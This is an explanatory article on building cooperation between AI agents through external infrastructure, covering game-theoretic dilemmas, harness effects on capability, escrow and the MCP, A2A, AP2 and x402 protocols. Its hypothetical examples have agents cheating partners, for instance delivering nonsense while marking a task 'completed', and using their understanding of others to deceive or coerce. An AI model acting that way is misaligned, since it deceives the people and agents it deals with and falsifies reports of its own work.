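# Building cooperation between AI agents outside the models: protocols, identity, commitments, escrow and dispute resolution

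## Why AI agents fail to cooperate, and the argument for building outside the model

An AI agent is a model (a trained network with its weights) together with the memory, tools and software that let it act for a user, for instance by booking services or spending money. Companies and private users have started to give agents such tasks, so agents now deal with one another on behalf of people whose interests differ. These dealings can go wrong even when every agent does exactly what its user wants. Some researchers therefore propose leaving the models unchanged and building outside them, with shared protocols, proof of identity, enforceable promises, escrow (money that a third party holds until a condition is met) and ways to settle disputes.

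### The prisoner's dilemma between two agents

Suppose that one company's agent buys a batch of translations from another company's agent and pays in computing credits. The translations cost the seller 1 unit of effort and bring the buyer 2. The credits are worth 1 to the buyer, which has more than it can use, and 2 to the seller. An honest exchange therefore doubles what each side has. But the seller's agent could deliver a file of worthless text, the buyer's agent could transfer credits that are about to expire, and neither can check the goods before it has sent its own. In the usual terms, to deal honestly is to cooperate and to cheat is to defect. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell:

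| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Buyer defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test cooperation between agents built on language models. If the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the seller defects, the buyer gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The buyer gets 1 more by defecting in either case, and so does the seller, so two agents that each do their best for their own users end with 1 apiece when both could have had 2. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either party could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. A social dilemma is any situation in which each party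 gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

Understanding the game better does not help the agents cooperate, because each already knows every payoff in the table, and those payoffs give it a reason to cheat. In some games, more careful reasoning leads to a worse outcome. Tewolde and colleagues also use the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players receive that price. If they differ, both receive the lower price, adjusted by a $2 bonus for the player who named it and a $2 penalty for the other. Two players who name $5 without much thought get $5 each. A more careful player notices that $4 never does worse than $5 and sometimes does better. Once both have ruled out $5, the same reasoning favours $3 over $4, and then $2 over $3, so two perfectly careful players get $2 each.

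Talk fails for a different reason. The seller's agent benefits if the buyer's agent expects honest work, whether or not the work is honest. A promise of honest work therefore carries no information, and a sensible buyer ignores it.

A promise helps if it is both binding and conditional. Suppose the seller binds itself to cooperate if and only if the buyer does. The buyer then gets 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and both end with 2. An unconditional promise to cooperate would fail because the buyer would defect and take 3. A conditional promise that the seller could break would also fail, because the seller would do better by cheating once good credits had arrived. Social scientists call the inability to make credible promises or threats the commitment problem. A commitment device is anything that overcomes this problem, either by removing options or by penalizing a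 breach. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists the inability to commit among the key reasons why rational parties miss cooperative outcomes, and includes escrow and legal contracts among the remedies.

### Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

Cooperation can fail even when agents are not in a prisoner's dilemma. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperation as a field of AI research. It divides the ability to cooperate into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and uses small games to show where each is needed.

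Understanding means taking into account what others believe, want and are likely to do. For example, two researchers may be choosing a problem to work on. One strongly prefers problem C, and the other is happy to work on anything as long as they work together. The second researcher may pick the wrong problem if they don't know what the first prefers. Once they know, both researchers choose C, and neither has a reason to choose anything else.

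Agents need to communicate when there is more than one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 1 each, a hunter who goes after a hare always gets 0, and one who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2. Both know that hunting the stag together is better, but each may settle for the hare out of fear that the other will. Saying "stag" is enough to solve this, because a hunter who says it and is believed has every reason to hunt the stag. This makes the announcement credible, unlike an announcement of honesty in the prisoner's dilemma.

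Communication again becomes less effective as interests diverge. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Either can announce that it will drive straight on, but the other can pretend not to have heard. If one driver could visibly lock the steering wheel, it would be committed to driving straight, and the other would swerve. Dafoe and colleagues stress that conditional commitments, which the prisoner's dilemma calls for, are much harder for one party to construct alone than unconditional ones, because they bind it to a more complex pattern of behaviour. They suggest that most conditional commitments in use need the consent of several parties, as a legal contract does.

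Institutions, in the broad sense, are the rules that structure behaviour, from the convention of driving on one side of the road to courts and constitutions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when AI agents lack even a simple shared convention. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American rule that drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule that they pull to the left. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. The trained copies shared a goal, and each had a workable rule for reaching it, but they had no common rule.

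Understanding and communication are largely skills that a model can have to varying degrees. Institutions such as reputation systems, social norms and punishment are not properties of individuals at all, according to *Cooperative Infrastructure*, part of a course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field. Commitment depends partly on the agent and partly on institutions. An agent can sometimes bind itself, for example by taking a step that is hard to reverse, but the other devices that Dafoe and colleagues list (reputation, delegation to a trusted party, contracts and tamper-proof hardware) all depend on some social infrastructure. Without a court, a reputation or an escrow service, a very capable agent has much the same difficulty as a less capable one in getting the other side to believe its promise.

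### Progress on cooperation without progress on capability

Waiting for better models may solve only part of the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect better models to fix miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions, as in the driving experiment. For conflict, where agents' goals differ, they warn that outcomes may get worse as general capability improves, because agents also get better at pursuing their selfish incentives. Tewolde and colleagues cite findings consistent with this warning, in which reasoning models cooperate less than other models.

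Training agents to be kinder relies on every developer or user choosing to do so, and a company whose agent gives way to less scrupulous ones has a motive to stop. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that a remedy that requires modifying every agent's objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested parties develop the agents independently.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that skills central to cooperation are often dual-use. An agent can use its understanding of others to deceive them, and an agent that can commit to a peaceful agreement can also commit to a threat. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver who locks the wheel prevents a crash but gets a payoff of 1.5 and leaves the other driver with 0.5, whereas each would have received 1 if both had swerved. Clifton and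 Martin therefore argued for "differential progress on cooperative intelligence", meaning work on skills that reliably raise social welfare ahead of skills that are just as useful for coercion.

They distinguish safer skills from more dangerous ones, which is not quite the same as distinguishing cooperation from general capability. Whether even this narrower aim is achievable remains an open question. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for work on how far beneficial cooperative capabilities can be developed differentially.

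Infrastructure looks like a promising way around this difficulty because an escrow service, for example, gives an agent no new insight into its counterpart's weaknesses. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether commitment mechanisms that need everyone's consent favour cooperation over coercion, compared with those that one party can impose. Funders have begun to support research in this area. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* opened a fund for work on risks from large populations of agents deployed by many different parties, and the Foresight Institute has invited proposals to upgrade the norms, laws, rights and institutions on which cooperation rests. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* sets out a research agenda on which infrastructure choices support mutually beneficial outcomes, and why.

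### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case for working outside the model runs as follows.

1. Much failure to cooperate comes from the situation in which agents find themselves, and not from lack of skill.
2. Infrastructure can change that situation.
3. Building infrastructure makes no model more capable.
4. The cooperation gained in this way is good on balance.

Therefore people can advance cooperation separately from capability.

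No work cited here presents the argument in this form. Its parts come from different authors, and some parts are usually left unstated.

Dafoe and colleagues cite a body of scholarship that supports the claim about situations (step 1). This work, associated mainly with the political scientist James Fearon, holds that rational parties fail to cooperate only because they lack information or cannot commit. Tewolde and colleagues found direct evidence in one-shot social dilemmas without any added mechanism, where the recent models they tested defected throughout. This was true of large and small models, with or without reasoning, so a lack of skill is unlikely to be the cause. However, the payoffs in these games make defection the rational choice, so the result shows that a situation can be enough to cause failure. It doesn't show how much of the failure in real dealings has that cause, so the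 word "much" in step 1 is still a judgement.

Some evidence points the other way. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution over many rounds. Restraint can benefit an agent in this setting, because the others respond to greed by taking more themselves. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. Those models are old now, but at least part of their failure looks like poor play.

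Both Dafoe and colleagues and Tewolde and colleagues state that infrastructure can change the situation (step 2). For example, suppose the two agents in the translation deal accept a binding rule that whoever cheats an honest partner must pay that partner 1.5. A lone cheat then ends with 1.5 instead of 3, and its victim with 1.5 instead of 0. If its partner is honest, an agent gets 2 by being honest and 1.5 by cheating. If its partner cheats, it gets 1.5 by being honest and 1 by cheating. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the partner does, although the agents are the same and the rule creates no new wealth.

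Tewolde and colleagues prove a more general result about four families of mechanism: repeated play, reputation, delegation to a mediator, and contracts. If every player would prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of a one-shot game, adding any one of these mechanisms creates a larger game in which the players can reach that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. The theorem guarantees that such an equilibrium exists, but not that agents will find it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for instance, defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. Somebody must also be able to change the rules. In its course, the Cooperative AI Foundation identifies this as a crux for any centralised scheme, and adds that whoever controls the environment may not want to promote cooperation.

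Step 3, the claim that infrastructure makes no model more capable, is most often left unstated, probably because it seems to follow from the definition. Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as systems and protocols external to agents, so building it does not change a model's weights. But they offer the definition to mark out a field of work, not to show that capability stays fixed. An agent that can make binding promises can close deals it could not close before, and whether that makes it "more capable" depends on what is being measured.

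Dafoe and colleagues give the clearest statement of step 4, the claim that the resulting cooperation is good on balance. They hypothesize that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence tend to raise welfare overall, for three reasons. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and Dafoe and colleagues expect the second-order harm to others to be smaller in many cases. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, just as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched. Third, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones over the long run of biological and human history.

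However, the hypothesis is about competence. Applying it to infrastructure requires a further assumption, rarely stated, that what holds for skills also holds for escrow services and contracts. The hypothesis also requires that increases in competence be broadly distributed. Chan and colleagues note that better cooperation between agents could come at the expense of those outside the arrangement, including people less able to use the technology.

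## What lies outside a model, and what "more capable" means

Step 3 of the argument is that infrastructure makes no model more capable. Whether that holds depends on where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, and on what counts as a capability. Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols that are outside agents and shape how they interact with their environments and what effects they have. System-level interventions, by contrast, change the agent itself, for example through fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of examples), prompting, or filtering a model's training data.

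Chan and colleagues compare this to traffic safety. Driver training is a system-level intervention, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras are infrastructure. A roundabout can reduce crashes without making anyone a better driver. The two approaches often complement each other, since a traffic light does little for drivers who haven't learned its signals.

Infrastructure can be sorted by function. Attribution ties actions and facts to particular agents or people, interaction shapes how agents deal with others, and response addresses harm once it occurs.

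| Function | Infrastructure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links an agent or its actions to a person or company |
| | Certification | Lets others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
| | Agent IDs | Identify a particular running agent and link to facts about it |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic to an online service apart from other traffic |
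| | Oversight layers | Let a user or manager step in and reject an action |
| | Inter-agent communication | Carries messages between agents |
| | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements between agents |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of events that could cause harm |
| | Rollbacks | Void or undo an agent's actions |

Chan and colleagues consider communication protocols and commitment devices the most important of these for cooperation problems. Oversight layers and rollbacks mainly address misuse and malfunction, but they can support cooperation too. For example, two users might let their agents trade on the condition that the payment is refunded if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other.

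The definition excludes memory systems and cloud computing, which agents need just to run. It also excludes laws and regulatory action, although infrastructure can help apply them. When studying cooperation, it makes sense to also include some institutions, such as arbitration panels, because an escrow account is of little use if nobody can decide who gets the money.

### Where the boundary runs

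Step 3 refers to models, while the definition refers to agents. An agent is a model paired with software that researchers call a harness or scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as the procedures that determine what input the model receives, how the system executes the model's actions and when the work stops. An agent's memory file is outside the model but part of the agent, so improving it doesn't change the model, but it doesn't count as agent infrastructure either.

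A protocol that connects agents to tools is outside the agent. The Model Context Protocol, for example, is an open standard that lets a server offer data, prompt templates and tools to AI applications. The connector in the user's application is part of the agent, but Chan and colleagues treat the services that answer its calls as part of the environment. The same protocol can deliver both a calculator, which does work the model would otherwise do itself, and a payment service, which lets the agent deal with somebody else. Only the payment service has much to do with cooperation.

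A shared message board is also outside the model if several agents use it to deal with one another. Chan and colleagues compare such systems to Slack and Google Docs, which help people work together, and they include systems both within and between companies. A file in which a single agent leaves notes for itself is memory, even if the software is identical. Some boards will serve both purposes, so a researcher who wants to credit a gain to communication has to check that agents are not just using the board to remember their own work.

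A mediator that is itself an AI model is still outside the agents that use it, because it acts as a third party between them. Chan and colleagues likewise allow a trusted automated system to take a human's place in an oversight layer. But if two weak negotiators hand their decisions to a strong model and get a better deal, the gain could come from the mediator's rule or from the model's intelligence. Replacing the model with a simple program that follows the same rule would separate the two effects. If someone had to train a better model to serve as the mediator, the infrastructure did require progress in capability, though not in the agents that use it.

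A contract is outside the agent, but a prompt that explains it is inside. Chan and colleagues list prompting as a system-level intervention, and a prompt changes what the model works from. The contract moves money regardless of how well it is explained. In practice the two are used together, because an agent cannot respond to a penalty it has never heard of. Stating the terms is still different from asking the agent to be fair, which tries to change how it behaves under any terms. One way to separate the effects of the contract and the prompt is to keep the wording, truthfully tell the agents that nobody will enforce the contract, and attribute any remaining cooperation to the text.

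Training a model to use a protocol changes the model, even though the protocol stays outside it. In coding agents, the effect can be large. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested a model that its developers had fine-tuned on records of work under one harness, OpenHands. The model solved 49.7% of 500 real software problems under OpenHands but only 20.4% under mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler harness. Before fine-tuning, it solved 25.2% and 14.0%. Fine-tuning therefore added 24.5 points under OpenHands but only 6.4 under mini-SWE-agent, so most of the gain did not carry over. Another fine-tuned model did worse than the model it was fine-tuned from under a third harness, which could not read the format of the fine-tuned model's commands.

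*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes the same tendency on simple web tasks, where further training made a model's preferences among actions specific to the harness it trained under. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes skills that transfer well across six families of harness. A model trained on one format of contract could plausibly come to depend on that format or learn skills that transfer to others.

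### Model, system and group capability

"More capable" can mean three things. Model capability is what the model can do alone. System capability is what one agent can do with the infrastructure, and group capability is what many agents can do together using that infrastructure.

Suppose the two agents in the translation deal gain access to an escrow service, which holds both the credits and the translations until it has checked them. The seller's model translates as well as before. The buyer's agent can now buy from strangers who would otherwise have cheated it, so its system capability has risen. The two agents can now reach 2 each, where they previously ended with 1, so their group capability has also risen.

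Research on harnesses shows how much a system's capability can change with little change to the model. A harness is part of the agent, so this research is evidence about infrastructure only by analogy. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and expresses each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the model's score on a benchmark as much as five times the training compute would have.

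Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some were above 20. "Without expensive retraining" can still mean some training. Toolformer, a model that could use a calculator and a search engine, needed fine-tuning that used about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. Other techniques did not change the weights. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on one language benchmark. A scaffold in which a model plans, remembers and learns from its mistakes gave more than 10 on a programming benchmark, though it cost about 80 times as much to run. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and are not highly confident in any single one.

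ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives a more direct comparison, with scores for the same OpenAI model under two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal. The Standard harness carries forward only the model's own notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

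ARC Prize treats these scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models under a common, minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its provider built for it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly recommends, for agent benchmarks in general, that researchers interested in the model test it under several scaffolds, while those interested in a deployed product can treat model and scaffold as a single object.

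Changing the harness often makes much less difference than this. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. The exceptions did not favour any one harness. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3% of the variation in success to the scaffold, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task.

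These studies compare one working harness with another, so they do not show what a model could do without one. Similarly, replacing one sound escrow service with another might change cooperation very little, even if introducing escrow had changed it a great deal.

### The removal test

Removing the infrastructure helps to establish which capability has changed. The test compares the agent's scores before it had the infrastructure, while it has it, and after it is removed. If performance returns to its starting level, the infrastructure supplied the gain and the agent retained none of it. If performance stays above that level, something in the agent has changed, perhaps through training or lessons saved in memory. If performance falls below that level, the agent has come to depend on the infrastructure. Each score needs several runs, because Liu and Han's reruns show how much results vary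 when nothing has changed.

Tewolde reports a comparison that comes close to this test for group capability. On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation), the same six models averaged 0.072 with no mechanism and 0.801 with contracts. The models were not trained in between, so the gain depends on the contracts, and there is no reason to expect it to last without them.

The result is less clear when a model trains alongside the software around it. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined a system in which one model writes harnesses and another, the Solver, uses them to carry out household tasks in a text simulation. Training alternated between the two models. Wu and colleagues saved the Solver at two stages and tested each version both with the same harness and with only a basic program that executes actions. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

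| | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Solver | 82.5 | 78.5 |
| Later Solver | 48.0 | 31.0 |

With the harness, success fell by 47.5 points between the two stages. Without it, success fell by 34.5 points, which reflects a decline in the Solver itself. The remaining 13 points come from a worsening fit between the Solver and the harness. Removing the harness helps the later Solver but does not restore its earlier performance. Wu and colleagues suspect that the Solver learned worse habits from training under badly matched harnesses, but their comparison cannot establish the cause.

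Another way to check whether a gain lies outside the weights is to move the external part to a different model, since such a gain may carry over. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a harness developed automatically with GPT-5.4 that raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8% with no further adjustment. Such gains are fragile, however. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that automatically developed harnesses gave no average improvement on tasks outside the set used to develop them.

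For model capability, step 3 is nearly true by definition, because building infrastructure doesn't change a model's weights. The exceptions are the cases above, in which developers train a model to use the infrastructure or build a better model to run it. Records of agents' dealings could also become training data for later models.

For system capability, step 3 is an empirical claim, and whether it holds will depend on the infrastructure and the agent. Escrow may only protect an agent from fraud in deals it could already make, or it may also let the agent hire specialists for work it could not do alone. The gain may also differ between strong and weak agents.

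If the infrastructure works, step 3 cannot be wholly true of group capability, because binding contracts are meant to let a group reach outcomes it could not reach before. How far this gain extends is an open question. A contract system might help agents only with the kind of exchange it was designed for, or it might help them organise almost anything, including projects that nobody else wants.

### Which capability matters for risk

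A critic can accept that infrastructure leaves models unchanged and still worry about it, because what an agent can do to people depends on system capability, which includes the agent's tools and connections. A fraud that requires ten cooperating agents is just as harmful if the ten models are the same as last year's. Davidson and colleagues raise a similar concern about improvements made after training. Connecting a model to laboratory robots, for example, could give it a dangerous ability in chemistry, and many more people can afford such additions than can afford to train a leading model. They suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin at capability levels below those currently considered hazardous, because later additions may close the gap. The same reasoning would apply to a new market or contract system that lets agents combine their abilities.

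Defenders of infrastructure can reply that it is easier to withdraw than a trained model. The operator of an escrow service can close it or admit only agents that meet certain conditions, whereas nobody can undo the training of weights already in circulation. Chan and colleagues describe several such controls. A service could shut its agent channel while a malicious program spreads among agents, and keep the channel for human users open. A certification system could warn agents about others that lack particular safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. Access to rollbacks could depend on how reliable an agent has proved to be. These controls also apply to agents built on any model, including models whose developers would refuse to change them.

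The reply is strongest for infrastructure that somebody operates. A company that hosts a model can also withdraw it or restrict its users, and a published protocol is as hard to recall as published weights. So the contrast depends partly on who holds the system, not only on whether it lies inside or outside the model. Even after infrastructure is withdrawn, agents keep the money and contacts they had gained, and any model trained on it keeps what it learned.

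Widespread adoption also makes a protocol hard to replace. Chan and colleagues point to the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce routes for internet traffic, and which has no way to verify those announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. A verifiable version has been slow to spread, and any network that abandons a common protocol risks losing the traffic that depends on it. An escrow or contract system that millions of agents relied on would be similarly hard to switch off, so its designers would need to build in conditions on access, and a way to change them, before it was widely adopted.

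## Protocols for communication and payment between agents

An interaction protocol is a set of rules that lets agents built by different companies deal with each other. It specifies how one agent finds another, what a message may contain, how an agent hands over a task and how a user authorises a payment. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the commercial motive is to spare businesses from building a custom connection between each pair of agents or tools.

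Four protocols cover most of what agents need to communicate and make payments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give work to another. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user has allowed an agent to buy. The fourth, x402, lets a program charge for a single web request.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks her agent to get a 40-page manual translated into Portuguese for at most $200. No standard prescribes the sequence below, and a real purchase might use only one or two of the protocols.

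The agent first fetches the manual from the company's document store through MCP. In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July, each request includes the protocol version, the tool being called, the details of the call and the identity of the application that sent it, so the server can handle it without information from earlier requests. If a tool needs the user's approval partway through, the server returns a result marked "input required" with a question for the user, and the application repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this feature to show users the cost of a new project before creating it.

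The agent then looks for a translator through A2A, which Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. A seller publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card lists who runs the agent, what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. It also lists the types of connection the seller supports, in order of preference. The buyer's agent takes the first type it can use, and gives up if there is none.

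Next, the buyer's agent sends a message, which may contain text, raw data, a link or structured data such as a filled-in form. The seller's agent opens a task with its own identifier. The task starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". It can pause if the seller's agent needs something, for instance to know whether the user wants European or Brazilian Portuguese. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The buyer's agent sees these states and the finished file, but not the seller's model, memory, tools or plan.

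Payment goes through AP2, and its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives the user two ways to approve it. If she is present, her agent gets a checkout, which is the seller's cryptographically signed statement of the goods and price. She sees the checkout on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls and no language model can alter, and signs her approval there. If she will be away, she signs an "open mandate" before there is a checkout, setting limits such as the $200 maximum and an expiry date. When her agent gets a checkout within those limits, it signs a "closed mandate" for that checkout with its own key and attaches the open mandate to show that it had permission.

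Each purchase has two mandates. The seller checks the Checkout Mandate, which shows that the agent may buy these goods. The company that supplies the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandate, which shows that the agent may pay for them. Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different order. The seller and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

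While working on the manual, the seller's agent might need a technical dictionary that charges for each lookup. x402 handles this kind of purchase. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in commerce between agents, describes the exchange. The agent asks for an entry, and the dictionary's server replies with the web's long-standing code 402, "Payment Required", and instructions that a program can read. The agent pays, without needing an account with the dictionary, and repeats its request. When the translation is ready, the seller's agent delivers the file and marks the task "completed".

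### How far companies have adopted them

MCP and A2A are the more established of the four. The Model Context Protocol project reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits, though downloads are only a rough measure of use. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and IBM merged a rival protocol into it that August. A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after open standards for agents. More than 150 organisations support A2A, by Ghumare's count.

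The payment protocols are less settled. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for sign-in standards. Lumar, a company that assesses how ready websites are for agents, had found no verified third-party use of AP2 in production by late July 2026.

x402 has wide backing but an uneven record of use. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, contributed the protocol to a new foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services. HODL FM's *Big tech backs x402 open payment protocol*, a cryptocurrency news report that relays figures from Dune Analytics, puts x402's peak at 13.7 million transactions in one week of November 2025. In the first months of 2026, the weekly figure was between about 29,000 and 1.1 million. x402 also has competition. Bloomberg's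 *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) counts at least two standards for payments between machines. One alternative is the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe wrote with Tempo, a payments blockchain, and which Mao and colleagues judged the most mature in operation in early 2026. Stripe is also a member of the x402 Foundation.

### Agents that negotiate their own formats

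All four protocols depend on people agreeing on a standard first. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposed that agents work out message formats themselves. The paper argues that no single format is versatile, cheap to run and easy to adopt at once. Plain English can express almost anything, and any language model can read it, but each message needs a call to a model, which costs money and can introduce mistakes. A fixed format is cheap to process, but a programmer has to build support for it, and it covers only the subjects its designers had in mind.

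The Agora system lets agents start in plain English and move to a fixed format when the same kind of exchange recurs. In one demonstration, an agent for a London tour company repeatedly asked a weather agent for forecasts. The two eventually agreed on a written "protocol document", which said that a request would contain a place and a date, and that the reply would contain the temperature, the rainfall and one of four words for the weather. Each agent then wrote a short program to handle its side, so later forecasts needed no language model.

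Agents refer to a protocol document by its hash, so no central authority has to assign names. An agent that receives an unfamiliar hash can download the document, check that the text matches the hash, and either write a program to implement the protocol or let its model handle the request. Two agents that have never interacted can therefore use a format that others negotiated.

Negotiating the weather format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents, compared with an average of 2 cents for each exchange in English, so the format was cheaper overall by the third use. Marro and colleagues also ran a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents offering services such as taxis and food delivery. The researchers told the agents whom they could contact, but not how to talk to one another. The network cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with English alone. The models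 date from 2024. The savings come from repetition, so a network of mostly one-off deals would save less.

A similar proposal, the *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025), adds a stage in which both agents test their new programs together before relying on them. It leaves open how to reward agents for publishing the formats they have negotiated. This is a small social dilemma, because the agent that publishes a format does the work and everybody else can use it for free.

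### Why matching is not enough

In Agora's demonstrations, both sides wanted the message to get through, and the weather agent had nothing to gain from a false forecast. The agents faced a coordination problem, in which the parties want the same outcome and only have to match their choices. Protocols are good at solving coordination problems, but they do not by themselves solve a social dilemma, where an agent can send a well-formed promise and then break it.

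The stag hunt shows how much a message can do when agents' interests are close. Suppose two translation companies' agents are considering a joint bid for a large job, and each would have to prepare half of it. As in the stag hunt in the first section, each gets 1 if both prepare, an agent that prepares alone gets −1.2, and one that stays out gets 0. If an agent thinks the other will prepare with probability *p*, preparing is worth 1 × *p* − 1.2 × (1 − *p*), or 2.2*p* − 1.2, which is above 0 when *p* is more than about 55%.

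The translation deal is the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. If the other agent is honest with probability *p*, an honest agent gets 2 when the other is honest and 0 when it cheats, for an expected payoff of 2*p*. A cheating agent gets 3 or 1 in the same two cases, for an expected payoff of 2*p* + 1.

| Chance that the other side cooperates | Joint bid: prepare | Joint bid: stay out | Translation deal: be honest | Translation deal: cheat |
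|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.65 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | −0.10 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

In the joint bid, a message that raises an agent's confidence from 50% to 75% changes its best choice. In the translation deal, cheating is better by 1 in every row, so it remains the better choice even for an agent with complete confidence in the other side.

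A promise to prepare for the joint bid is believable, because an agent that plans to stay out gets 0 whether or not the other prepares, so it gains nothing by lying. But suppose staying out pays 0.5 when the other company prepares a bid that fails, perhaps because that company loses some customers to the one that stayed out. The game is still a stag hunt, since preparing together pays more. But even this little rivalry makes a promise to prepare weaker evidence of what an agent will do, because an agent that plans to stay out now benefits if the other prepares.

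The A2A rules that Ghumare describes keep messages in order. For example, an agent gets an error if it tries to cancel a finished task or reports progress on a task before opening it. The rules leave the quality of the work to the parties, so in the translation deal, the seller's agent can promise honest work, deliver 40 pages of nonsense and mark the task "completed" without breaking any of them.

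### Features that change incentives

Besides helping agents match, parts of these protocols make it hard to deny an agreement. In AP2, signed mandates are evidence that the user authorised a purchase, and the seller's signature on the checkout is evidence of the price. A seller can therefore accept an order from a stranger's agent with less fear that the user will later disown it.

This may not help if only the buyer is bound. Suppose AP2 guaranteed that the buyer would pay once the parties had agreed. In the translation deal, the seller would then get 2 for honest work and 3 for worthless text, so it would cheat. A buyer that foresaw this would not place the order, and each side would keep the 1 it started with.

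Signed records could still make a penalty work. Suppose a seller who cheats an honest buyer must pay the first section's penalty of 1.5 only if the buyer can prove its case, which happens with probability *q*. Cheating then pays 3 − 1.5*q*, compared with 2 for honest work, so the penalty deters the seller only if *q* is more than two-thirds. Mandates and receipts raise *q* in a dispute about what the user ordered or authorised. They help less in a dispute about quality, because they don't show whether the translation was good. AP2 sets out how to check this evidence but doesn't cover how to resolve disputes.

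AP2 also restricts the user's own agent, which its specification treats as a potential attacker. Ordinary software must check the mandates, even where a language model handles the rest of the conversation. After presenting an open mandate, the agent may not present another until it receives a rejection for the first. This rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several purchases with one permission.

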